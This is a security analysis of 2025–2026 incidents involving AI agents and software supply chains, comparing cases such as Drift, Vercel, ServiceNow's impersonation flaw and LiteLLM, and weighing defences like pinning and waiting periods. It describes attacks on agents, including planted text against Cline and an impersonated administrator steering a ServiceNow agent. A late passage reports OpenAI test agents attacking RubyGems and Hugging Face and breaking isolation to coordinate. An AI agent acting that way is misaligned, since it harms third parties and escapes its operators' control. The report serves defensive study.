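In Unit 42's report, a Chinese-speaking hacker used an AI agent to search for these servers. The hacker ran the model DeepSeek in an open-source program called Hermes Agent and sent it tasks through the messaging service Telegram. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent chose the Langflow flaw CVE-2026-33017, downloaded public attack code, and found 84 servers with FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected machines. Only one was running a vulnerable version, and its settings blocked the attack. The agent decided that Langflow was too small a target, compared ten other kinds of software, and chose n8n. It checked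 about 40 n8n servers in China and tried to attack the three running vulnerable versions, but none had a publicly accessible form. A scan of more than 50 others found none either. Unit 42 recovered no human instructions after the initial task. Unit 42 could read all this because the agent, when asked to share files, had put the hacker's entire home folder on the internet.

Unit 42 concludes that the agent came close to succeeding, since only the owners' settings stopped it. That is reasonable for Langflow, where auto-login is the default, but less convincing for n8n, because the flaw needs a kind of form that the agent never found. An ordinary script could have checked the versions of 40 servers as fast as the agent, which Unit 42 credits with doing hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes. The agent's more unusual ability was to give up on one product and choose another without being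 told to. The hacker did more damage by hand, stealing data from three organizations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a remote-access product, and executing commands on 11 servers that ran Marimo, a programming tool.

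## Salesloft Drift and ServiceNow: the tokens and identities of hosted agents

Unlike the owner of an exposed Langflow server, a company that uses a vendor's hosted agent has no server to update or take offline. The agent runs on the vendor's machines, where it holds tokens for the customer's accounts or acts under an identity on the vendor's platform. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a chat agent, to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Two months later, ServiceNow, whose platform many large companies use for their help desks, fixed a flaw that let an outsider pose as any user and give instructions to a customer's agents.

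### How attackers got Drift's tokens

Drift belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Salesforce issued OAuth tokens for the connection, and Drift stored them. The safety of the customers' Salesforce data therefore also depended on Salesloft's cloud account, though SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved Salesforce app.

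Salesloft traced the attack to its GitHub account, according to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. Attackers had access to the account between March and June 2025. They downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into GitHub, how they got from there into Amazon's cloud, or why it kept the tokens there. According to SpecterOps, Salesloft stored deployment secrets in GitHub, so anyone who controlled GitHub could also enter the Amazon environment. Salesloft's statement doesn't confirm this, but it would fit the workflows the attackers set up, since the LiteLLM and MemTensor attackers later used workflows to extract secrets.

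### What they took from Salesforce

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a customer's Salesforce, then exported large amounts of data. They deleted their query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived.

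Google believes the attackers mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the exported data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Support cases can contain such credentials because people sometimes paste them in when asking for help. A customer who used a list of Drift's tokens to work out its reach would have counted Salesforce but probably missed the other systems that credentials stored there could open.

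On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. By 28 August Google had confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email, which connects to customers' mailboxes, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

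Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. By September, The Hacker News reported, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. The true number probably lies between these figures, but neither is a reliable count. The software company Elastic, for example, received no notification. It investigated anyway and found that its Salesforce data was safe but that Drift Email had exposed one mailbox.

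### Why passwords and second factors did not help

Passwords and second factors protect logins, but an agent that already holds an OAuth token doesn't need anyone to log in again. The attackers who presented Drift's tokens to Salesforce didn't need a password or a second factor.

A customer could therefore have required a second factor from every employee and still lost its data. Changing passwords might not have helped either, because a token can stay valid after the password changes, so the remedy was to revoke the tokens.

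Customers had some chance of noticing the attack. Of the 20 internet addresses Google published, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Drift's own servers would have had little reason to connect through Tor, so those requests should have looked odd to anyone checking the Drift connection's logs.

Drift was valuable to the attackers because it held tokens for hundreds of companies, much as Smithery held its customers' API keys. Google's report doesn't describe anyone tricking the chat agent, and an ordinary calendar app with the same tokens would have been just as useful.

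### Vercel and Context.ai

In April 2026 Vercel, the cloud company that runs the skills.sh registry, disclosed a breach that began at the maker of an AI tool. Vercel (2026) describes the attacker's path:

1. The attacker compromised Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool connected to its users' Google accounts.
2. Through that access, the attacker took over a Vercel employee's work account at Google.
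3. The Google account gave access to the employee's Vercel account.
4. From there, the attacker moved through Vercel's internal systems and decrypted environment variables belonging to customers.

Trend Micro dates the start of the attack to about February 2026, when password-stealing malware called Lumma Stealer infected Context.ai. The following month, Context.ai found and stopped an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, notified one customer and closed the environment. Context.ai learned only after hearing from Vercel that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens, which closing the environment did not cancel. The attacker appears to have used one of these tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

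Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's AI Office Suite with a work account. A list of Vercel's suppliers might therefore not have included Context.ai. Vercel's bulletin doesn't explain how the attacker went from a token, which normally carries limited permissions, to control of the employee's whole Google account.

Vercel lets customers mark an environment variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value back. The attacker decrypted variables that were not marked sensitive. Vercel told customers to replace any keys stored in those variables, and warned that deleting a project or an account was not enough because the stolen keys might still open other systems.

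The bulletin refers to "a limited subset" of customers and a small number of further accounts that Vercel found when it widened its search, but it doesn't give a total. Vercel and several partners confirmed that nobody had tampered with the npm packages Vercel publishes, which many websites depend on. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

The compromise of Context.ai exposed keys belonging to Vercel's customers, who had probably never heard of the company. It may have affected others too, since Vercel estimated that the tool had hundreds of users across many organizations.

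### ServiceNow: a shared secret and an email address

The ServiceNow flaw, CVE-2025-12420, didn't require a stolen token. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni discovered it and named it BodySnatcher.

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows fixed scripts for tasks such as resetting a password. Companies often connect it to Slack or Microsoft Teams so employees can get help without logging in to ServiceNow. ServiceNow then has to verify that each message came from an approved connection and identify which employee wrote it.

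An approved connection can identify itself with a secret that it sends along with the message. To identify the employee, ServiceNow can automatically link the person on the outside service to a ServiceNow account. When the company added support for AI agents, it supplied new connections that did both of these things badly:

- Every customer's system had the same secret, so anyone who learned it could send messages to any customer where these connections were active.
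- Account linking required only an email address, without a second factor. Someone with the secret could write as any employee whose address they knew.

AppOmni considered these two mistakes fairly minor on their own. The chatbot could only follow its scripts, and its replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. An attacker could at most have sent the human support staff a convincing request in a colleague's name.

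AI agents made the same mistakes much more serious. Costello found that an outsider could use the chat connection to call an internal script that started agents. ServiceNow's separate interface for outside agents required a login, but it passed requests into the same queue as the chat connection. An agent would run if it was active and the request arrived in the name of a user with permission to run it. Customers generally believed, wrongly, that the agent also had to be deployed to a chat channel.

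### What AppOmni demonstrated

Costello posed as an administrator and sent instructions to an example agent that ServiceNow had installed with the application. The agent could create records in any table, including those that control logins and permissions. It created a new user account and gave it the administrator role. Costello then set the account's password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in with full control of the system.

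The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked the person giving the instructions, who in this case was the attacker. Costello couldn't see the question, so the demonstration allowed time for the agent to ask it and then Costello sent an approval. The confirmation step could not stop an impostor whom the platform had already accepted as the administrator, though it might have caught a mistake by the agent.

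### The fix and the search for victims

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials, removed the example agent and emailed its customers. ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and supplied updates to customers who run their own, according to its advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January, 74 days after the fix.

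Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reported no known exploitation of the flaw. CISA's assessment of 14 January, included in GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, also lists none. But an attack could have been hard to recognize because ServiceNow would have processed the attacker's messages under a real employee's identity.

AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability discovered so far. That is hard to accept, because criminals had been breaking into Langflow servers through a remote code execution flaw since April 2025. AppOmni's warning about similar mistakes elsewhere is more useful, because customers can build their own connections and agents on ServiceNow, and the October fix doesn't repair connections they set up with the same weak account linking. AppOmni notes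 that requiring a second factor when linking accounts would have stopped the impersonation.

### The confused-deputy problem

A confused deputy is a program with broad rights that uses them for a caller who lacks them. Suppose a company gives its help-desk agent access to all personnel files so that employees can ask how much holiday they have left. An intern, who has no right to see the director's salary, asks the agent for it. The agent's request to the personnel system carries the agent's credential and doesn't identify the intern. The system therefore checks only the agent's permissions and returns the salary.

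The intern in this example only had to ask the agent. Nobody needed to steal a credential, exploit a flaw in the personnel system or deceive the agent. Prompt injection adds deception, because the agent acts for an outsider while appearing to work for its user.

Microsoft sells an agent with this risk, Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. *How to Connect Azure SRE Agent to Azure MCP* (dbandaru, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, warns that once the agent is connected to Azure MCP, anyone allowed to use it effectively inherits the permissions of its managed identity. The post suggests creating separate agents, with separate identities, for different groups of users.

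### The agent's own identity or the caller's rights

Developers can deal with the problem by letting the agent keep its own broad identity and having it check what each caller is allowed to do, or by making it act with the caller's permissions, so that the service it accesses does the checking.

In Microsoft's examples, an agent that summarizes system events overnight needs its own access because nobody is signed in. A support agent that reads tickets can use the signed-in employee's rights, so it sees only the tickets that employee may see.

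An agent that acts with the caller's rights usually relies on a token exchange called the on-behalf-of flow. As Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes, the user signs in to an application, which passes the user's token to the agent. If the user has consented, the agent can exchange that token for one that works with the service it needs. The service then applies the user's permissions to the request.

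| | Agent's own identity | Caller's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Whose permissions the service checks | The agent's | The caller's |
| Can start work with nobody signed in | Yes | Usually not |
| Most that a junior employee could obtain | Everything the agent can reach | What that employee can already reach |
| What has to work | The agent's check on each caller | The identification of the caller |

An agent that many people share is generally safer if it runs with the caller's rights, but the ServiceNow flaw showed that this depends on identifying the caller correctly. ServiceNow's agents ran as the user who called them, and the example agent made only changes that an administrator is allowed to make. However, the platform misidentified the caller, and an attacker who can choose whom to impersonate will choose an administrator.

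### The Azure SRE Agent flaws

Azure SRE Agent combines the two approaches. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, it uses its own managed identity if that identity has permission for an action. Otherwise, it asks to use a user's permissions through the on-behalf-of flow, and gives them up when the action is complete. Only people with the agent's administrator role can approve the request.

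The agent's identity may have much broader rights than the ordinary user who asks it for a repair. In an example from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, the agent drafts a repair plan but can't carry it out until an administrator approves it. This protection depends on the agent service correctly checking who is asking and who is approving.

On 6 August 2026 Microsoft disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-62830, in which the service had failed to make some such check. In a one-sentence description, copied in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), Microsoft said that missing authorization let an attacker who already had some access gain more privileges over the network. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.9 out of 10, partly because an attacker needed only low-level access and could affect systems beyond the agent.

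Microsoft didn't specify which check was missing. *CVSS 9.9 Flaw in Azure SRE Agent Breaks OBO Flow* (Callahan, 2026) blames the on-behalf-of flow, but nothing in Microsoft's description supports that. The missing check could equally have been one protecting the agent's own identity. The flaw is good evidence that an agent service can fail to check its callers, but ServiceNow is the clearer example of how acting with the caller's rights can go wrong.

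Microsoft considered attacks through the flaw less likely, according to Cisco Talos (2026), and its record lists working attack code as unproven. A second critical flaw in the agent followed on 8 October. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-69435* (2026) classifies it as server-side request forgery, in which a caller gets a server to send requests to places the caller can't reach directly. This is another form of the confused-deputy problem, because the caller exploits the server's network access. Microsoft scored this flaw 9.6 and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

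Customers can still choose how much the agent's identity can do. Microsoft offers a "Reader" level for agents that only diagnose problems, which would probably give an attacker less access than the "Privileged" level. But even a Reader agent can close alerts and change monitoring settings across a whole Azure subscription, which would help an intruder stay unnoticed.

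## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares thirteen of the main cases. "Unknown" means that the incident reports cited for that case don't settle the point.

| Case | First weakness | Where the attacker's code or instructions ran | Privileges gained | Time live or exposed | Who noticed | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026 | Trivy workflow that ran strangers' commands | Release pipelines, then machines with the malicious LiteLLM versions | Pipeline secrets, cloud and model keys | Trivy action about 12 h; LiteLLM 2 h 32 min | A LiteLLM user whose laptop froze | Breaches at the European Commission (Trivy) and Mercor (LiteLLM) |
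| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Leaked master key that nobody revoked | Machines that installed the release | Cloud credentials, the gateway's stored keys | Key 136 days before its first known use; release 1 h 43 min on PyPI | An Upwind researcher | Attacker tested stolen Amazon credentials; no named victim by 26 October |
| MemOS, September 2026 | Unknown | Inside an OpenClaw agent, or in any program that imported the Python library | Developer, cloud and publishing credentials | Unknown | Security researchers | Unknown |
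| Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026 | Unknown | Any Python program on the machine | Azure and pipeline credentials | Under 1 h | Unknown | At most 50 captured requests; victims unknown |
| Nx, August 2025 | Workflow that ran pull request titles as commands | Developers' machines, partly through their coding agents | GitHub and npm tokens, other keys | 4 h 12 min | A user | Over 2,000 secrets leaked; thousands of private repositories made public |
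| Cline, February 2026 | Agent with a shell that read strangers' issue titles | GitHub's machines, then users' machines | Publishing tokens | About 8 h | A researcher found the flaw; unknown for the release | About 4,000 downloads of a release that installed OpenClaw |
| ClawHavoc skills, early 2026 | Registry that published skills without review | Users' machines, through an agent or a person | Passwords, SSH keys, cryptocurrency wallets | Unknown | Security companies | Unknown |
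| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Users' trust in a copy of an official server | Inside the MCP server | Every email the agent sent | Unknown | Koi | Emails copied to the author; number of victims only estimated |
| Langflow, 2025–2026 | No login by default, plus software flaws | The orchestrator | Stored cloud, model and database keys | Months on some servers | Security companies, largely through decoys | Unknown; most evidence comes from decoys |
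| n8n, January 2026 | Upload form that accepted other kinds of request | No code at first; the attacker read files | Potentially every stored credential | Until each owner updated | Cyera | Unknown |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Unknown route into a GitHub account | Customers' Salesforce accounts, through valid tokens | Customer records, some mailboxes | 12 days from first theft to revocation | Unknown | 22 companies said it affected them |
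| Context.ai and Vercel, early 2026 | Password-stealing malware at Context.ai | Vercel's internal systems | Customers' environment variables | Unknown | Context.ai found the first intruder; unknown at Vercel | Some customers' variables decrypted |
| ServiceNow, October 2025 | Shared secret and account linking by email address alone | Customers' own agents | Administrator rights | Fixed a week after the report; start unknown | AppOmni | None known |

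The last column is the least reliable. Companies rarely announce that they have lost a key, and some never find out.

### Credentials that outlived the first fix

The maintainers of Trivy, LiteLLM and Cline knew about the problem and had started to fix it, but each had missed a credential that still worked. Akamai (2026) reports that TeamPCP's attack on Trivy on 19 March used a token stolen about three weeks earlier. LiteLLM's master key still worked months after the leak, and Cline's npm token still worked eight days after the company first tried to delete it. Context.ai closed the cloud environment an intruder had entered, but this didn't cancel the tokens the intruder had probably already copied.

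In these cases the maintainers could easily check that the visible fault was gone, because the file had disappeared from GitHub or the server had shut down. There is no such sign that a copied token has stopped working. Cline did check, but its management page didn't show the copied token.

Nx's first fix failed for another reason. It left the flawed workflow on older branches, and the publishing token leaked only after that fix. The attackers behind postmark-mcp and the ClawHavoc skills didn't need stolen credentials to publish them, so there were none to revoke. ServiceNow replaced its shared credentials in the same round of fixes that removed the example agent.

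### One theft supplies the next

TeamPCP's campaign is the clearest example. Datadog Security Labs reports that the campaign hit Trivy, npm, Aqua's internal GitHub and Checkmarx before LiteLLM and Telnyx. PyPI describes a cycle of stolen tokens and compromised packages that continues as long as it produces new credentials.

According to PyPI, most malware on the registry arrives as new packages, hidden among the 700 to 800 projects created there each day. An attacker with a stolen publishing token can instead add malware to a package that people already use. In six of the thirteen cases, attackers took over the releases of established projects. The attackers behind postmark-mcp and ClawHavoc published impostors, which is easier but requires finding users from scratch.

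Other attack chains were shorter. The Drift attackers searched customers' support cases for cloud keys, and the Nx attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to expose private repositories that held many more secrets.

The two LiteLLM attacks do not appear to form one chain, since Wang and Jensen trace the second to a key published in May, and nothing in their account depends on credentials stolen in March. The MemOS case doesn't show a chain either, because its malware could spread but nobody saw it do so. Whoever published the unauthorized Cline release had a token that could have started a new chain, but used it for a release that installed a harmless program.

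### Many keys in one place

LiteLLM gateways, Langflow servers and n8n servers all store credentials for many other systems, as Drift did. A company that runs its own gateway can list the credentials on it and move some of them elsewhere, but Drift's customers had no say in how Salesloft stored their tokens. A single intrusion at Salesloft potentially affected more than 700 organizations.

An attacker doesn't always need to start with broad credentials, and Cline is the best example. Its issue-sorting agent had almost no credentials, yet an attacker could use it to reach the publishing tokens through a shared cache. The postmark-mcp author needed only the permission to send email, which every user had given the server. In the ServiceNow demonstration, the platform accepted the attacker's claim to be the administrator, so the attacker didn't need any stored keys.

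### How long the attacks lasted and who noticed

The hijacked releases whose duration is known lasted from under an hour to about 12 hours. The cloned skills on skills.sh stayed up for three weeks, and attackers were still getting into Langflow through a flaw about a year after the fix. Popular packages have many users who may notice something odd, and PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM in March.

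But software that installs updates automatically can pick up a malicious version within a few hours. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's finding that 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM, and that 88% of them did not pin it to a version range that excluded the malicious releases. Anyone who installed one of those packages that morning could have received the malware without choosing to install LiteLLM.

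Outsiders made nearly all the discoveries whose source is known. Context.ai, an exception, found its own intruder but missed the stolen tokens. Publication bias probably explains part of this pattern, because security companies advertise what they find, while a company that catches an intruder early has little reason to write about it.

### The dispute over novelty

Badlani and Bansal, who work on security at Figma and Webflow, argue in *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (2026) that the risk from agent software is "the same category, stripped of every control" the industry had built. They cite a test in which OX Security submitted a malicious sample to eleven MCP server marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. They compare this to npm in 2011. npm introduced optional two-factor authentication in 2017, required it for top packages in 2022 and made signed provenance generally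 available in 2023.

The table strongly supports the claim that these weaknesses are in the same category as those in ordinary software. The first weakness is known in ten of the cases, and nine of those weaknesses, such as leaked keys, carelessly configured workflows and missing logins, could occur in software with no language model. Only the weakness in Cline required a model to follow planted text.

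The same attacks hit ordinary software. The attackers who reached LiteLLM through Trivy also reached Telnyx, which makes telephone software. In May 2026, according to Badlani and Bansal, attackers used the pipeline of TanStack, a family of web-development libraries, to publish 84 malicious versions of its packages. Those versions carried valid provenance, and LiteLLM's pipeline signed malware five months later.

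The claim about missing controls is less well supported. It fits ClawHub in early 2026, but in October LiteLLM had review, a second approval, short-lived publishing tokens and signatures. The postmark-mcp author published on npm, which already had most of the controls Badlani and Bansal list. Those controls mainly check who is publishing, and that author was entitled to publish the package.

One reason to think agents are different, given in OWASP's list of agent risks, is that they find and load components while running. Badlani and Bansal also cite this and call the resulting attack surface "fundamentally different", so their article supports both sides. But ordinary software can load code at run time too, as the editor extension Nx Console did. Having a model choose the component is newer, and may have happened in the PromptMink campaign.

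*Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), matches each of OWASP's ten risks for language models to a category of web attack, and nine of the ten to entries in CWE, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. These matches make the risks look familiar, but one of the CWE entries for prompt injection was written for language models. The survey also lists hostile instructions in natural language and the security of autonomous agents as unresolved problems.

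In four of the thirteen cases, attackers gave agents instructions in plain text or could have done so:

- Nx: the coding agents contributed little to the theft.
- ClawHavoc: the instructions to install a fake helper program could also fool a person with no agent.
- ServiceNow: nobody had to trick the model, but the login mistakes would have done much less damage without agents.
- Cline: planted text was enough to take control of the sorting agent, and the rest of the attack depended on that.

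This modestly supports the view that text itself has become a way to attack. Experiments such as Li and colleagues' tests of ClawHub skills suggest that these attacks could work more often than the incidents show. Criminals may have little reason to use them while leaked keys and open servers are so easy to find.

The argument about permissions has a similar weakness, because software other than agents can also have broad access. Trivy, a scanner, could read every secret in LiteLLM's release pipeline. Agents probably make such access more common, since they need credentials that work when nobody is present.

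Most of the attackers got in through ordinary security failures. Agents mattered more for what happened next at Cline and ServiceNow, where software that would once have sorted messages or followed a script could run commands or change permissions.

### When the intruder is an AI agent

In two incidents in 2026, the intruders were apparently AI agents under test at OpenAI. On 11 and 12 May, agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language, which stopped accepting new users until 16 May. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that three outside researchers attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents on circumstantial evidence, including hundreds of package names containing "oai". OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved but called their tasks benign, while RubyGems says it can't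 tell who wrote the packages. The agents also tried to steal users' API keys, and Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, says it is unclear whether they succeeded. In July, OpenAI agents spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish summary of the investigation, says that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. The RubyGems attack did not fit well with defenders' usual assumptions that an attacker is a person who wants something, such as money or secrets, and who fears arrest. The agents there were collecting public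 documents from British councils, and security companies could not work out why. A system with nothing worth selling may still be a target if it is useful for an agent's task, and the people running the agent may not know that it is attacking anyone.

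## Which defences would have stopped which attacks

Most defences work the same way whether the intruder is a criminal group or somebody's AI agent. Each blocks one step, such as installing a new release or sending stolen data out, and does little against an attacker who doesn't need that step. GitHub (2026), which owns npm, writes that no single capability can stop attacks that chain several weaknesses. Judging what a defence would have stopped involves some guesswork, since nobody has rerun these attacks with the defences in place.

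### Pinning with hashes

A hash pin pairs the version number with a short code computed from the file's contents, and the installer rejects any file that gives a different code. A project can also cover transitive dependencies by keeping a lock file, which lists the version and hash of every package it installs.

Pinning has the strongest evidence of the defences here because it worked during a real attack. LiteLLM reported that the March attack did not affect customers who ran its official Docker image, which pins its dependencies. Pinning versions would also have kept out LiteLLM's October release and the malicious versions of Nx, Cline, MemOS and Microsoft Agent Framework. Pinning to a hash matters when an attacker can change what an existing version refers to. Pipelines that referenced Trivy's action by version tag ran the malware on 19 March, but any that referenced it by commit hash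 kept running the old code.

Version pins often cover less than their owners think. FutureSearch had pinned LiteLLM in its project but not in the old MCP server on the engineer's laptop. The Nx Console extension fetched the newest Nx regardless of which version a project used.

Developers also have to update pinned versions, or known flaws stay in place. Pinning every dependency takes work. Three days after the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff reported that LiteLLM had pinned all its GitHub Actions but was still working on its CircleCI dependencies. Pinning also fails if a developer updates a lock file during the two hours when the malicious version is available, because the file then records the malware's hash as the correct one.

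### A one-day wait

A waiting period, or cooldown, deals with that last problem. The installer or update tool ignores a release until it has been public for a set time. The table shows 24 hours minus the time each malicious release was available.

| Malicious release | Time available | Margin with a one-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Under 1 h | Over 23 h |
| LiteLLM, October (PyPI) | 1 h 43 min | 22 h 17 min |
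| LiteLLM, March | 2 h 32 min | 21 h 28 min |
| Telnyx | 3 h 42 min | 20 h 18 min |
| Nx, main packages | 4 h 12 min | 19 h 48 min |
| Cline | About 8 h | About 16 h |
| Trivy's moved tags | About 12 h | None, because the versions looked old |
| Cloned skills on skills.sh | About 3 weeks | None |
| XZ Utils | About a month | None |

A one-day wait would have comfortably kept out all six hijacked packages. It would not have stopped the Trivy attack, because the version had been public for a long time and would have passed an age check. The table omits MemOS and postmark-mcp because their removal times are unclear.

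Some people object that malware goes unnoticed until somebody installs it, so if everybody waited a day to install new releases, the discovery would come a day later. The record partly supports this. Users raised the alarm about Nx, and about LiteLLM in March. They discovered the LiteLLM compromise because an unpinned install froze a laptop.

But security companies also examine new packages as they appear. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, credits StepSecurity's automated package analysis with detecting the TanStack attack in May. An Upwind researcher reported LiteLLM's October release after 26 minutes, and Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared about two hours after the upload. Some people will also always install early because they need a new feature. The objection is strongest for malware that automated analysis misses, and nobody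 knows how quickly scanners would have caught the March release without FutureSearch's report.

### Waiting and urgent fixes

A waiting period also delays good releases. The next table counts from the day each flaw became public and assumes a fix came out that day, except for CVE-2026-5027, where the count starts from the fix. The 36-hour figure comes from Security Affairs, and the others come from the cases above.

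| Flaw | First known attack | With a one-day wait | With a three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-40217 | Same day | Exposed for up to 1 day | Exposed for 2 to 3 days |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 20 h | Exposed for 4 h | Exposed for 52 h |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | 36 h | 12 h to spare | Exposed for 36 h |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | About 3 days | About 2 days to spare | Roughly even |
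| Langflow, CVE-2026-5027 | 36 days | 35 days to spare | 33 days to spare |

Delaying updates by even one day is too long for the fastest attacks, so one compromise is to exempt security fixes from the delay. GitHub did this in July 2026 with Dependabot, its tool for proposing dependency updates. Dependabot now waits three days by default before proposing an ordinary update, but proposes security updates immediately.

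This works only if someone labels the release as a security fix. n8n patched its file-reading flaw seven weeks before publishing an advisory, so an update tool would have treated that release as routine. Dependabot's wait also covers only the updates it proposes. An MCP launcher that fetches the newest version of every package would bypass it, so the installer needs its own delay.

An installer setting that checks package age matters more as agents install more packages, because people are unlikely to check each one by hand. Bloom Security, quoted by Adebayo (2026) in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's.

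### LiteLLM's plan to ship severe fixes privately first

In October 2026, LiteLLM tried to give enterprise customers a fix for a critical flaw before attackers learned about it. The flaw affected only deployments with an enterprise licence, and let an outsider become the gateway's administrator and, on some systems, run code. LiteLLM finished the fix on 6 October, then put the fixed versions in a temporary private registry and tried to notify every enterprise customer. It published the fix and advisory on 27 October.

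LiteLLM now assumes that attacks will follow the release of a fix, rather than the advisory as they used to, because a model can help attackers work out the flaw from the fix. The 20-hour Langflow attack makes this plausible, though those attackers had a published description of the flaw.

The company calls the pilot a success because customers could upgrade before attackers had the details. It does not say how many upgraded. Reaching customers was the hardest part, and the embargo lasted a week longer than planned. The company also had to build, test and publish every release twice, and its release engineers spent most of those three weeks on fixes for older versions.

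The malicious release of 21 October fell within the same three weeks. Wang and Jensen link the relaxed approval rule to a push for more releases. That push coincided with the embargo, but nothing published shows that the embargo caused the push.

The case against this approach is stronger for flaws in the public version, because its users would stay exposed without knowing it. The pilot avoided this problem, since everyone with the flaw was entitled to the private fix. An attacker with one customer's registry password could also find the flaw by comparing the private release with the public one, and somebody else may find it independently. Badlani and Bansal report that HackerOne paused its bug bounty for open-source software in March because AI-assisted researchers were finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. For a flaw that affects everybody, an embargo of a few days seems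 easier to defend than one of three weeks.

### Publishing without stored tokens

The attackers behind LiteLLM's March release and the Cline release used permanent publishing tokens some time after the theft. Trusted Publishing would have prevented this because its tokens soon expire, though the attackers might still have published something while their code was running in the pipeline. At Nx, the attacker could start the release workflow with altered code, so Trusted Publishing might only have changed how the attacker published.

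Several attackers in 2026 published through other people's trusted pipelines:

- On 1 June, attackers published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a credential-stealing worm. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that they used a maintainer's account to put a fake release workflow on temporary branches. npm accepted the packages, which carried valid provenance, and the protection on the main branch never came into play.
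- On 28 August, an attacker published ten malicious versions of a package with 671,000 monthly downloads. According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026), any GitHub user could start its release pipeline by commenting on a pull request.
- In September, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported another compromised package with valid provenance.

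LiteLLM's October release belongs with these. Provenance helps against uploads from outside the pipeline if users check for it, but it doesn't help much once the attacker controls the pipeline.

A project owner can close part of this gap by requiring a GitHub environment that only the main branch may use. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* points out that npm by default checks the repository and the workflow's file name but not the branch, so anyone who can push a branch can create a file with the right name and pass the check. An attacker with the owner's token, as at LiteLLM, could still change the environment setting.

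Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May, adds a check outside the pipeline by holding each new version until a maintainer approves it on npm with a second factor. This would probably have stopped the Nx and Cline releases, because a stolen publishing token would not have been enough to release a new version. LiteLLM publishes on PyPI, but the October attackers would have found a similar check there harder to remove than an approval rule stored on GitHub. Staged publishing is optional, and it requires a maintainer to be available for each release.

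Adoption of trusted publishing is incomplete. Commit's *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* (2026) checked only 27 of the most popular packages, so the proportion in its title is a rough estimate. philna.sh (2026), a maintainer's blog, describes steps that npm's documentation left out or made hard to find. Until September, npm allowed only one trusted pipeline per package. GitHub acknowledges in *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) that some maintainers kept a permanent token for releases that this pipeline couldn't handle.

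### The flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing

In June 2026 Bloom Security found that an attacker could publish new versions of some npm packages without stealing anything. Golan Myers, a researcher there, explains the cause in The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). GitHub gives every repository a permanent number, but npm recorded only the repository's name until the first successful release from it, so anyone who took over the name before then could publish the package.

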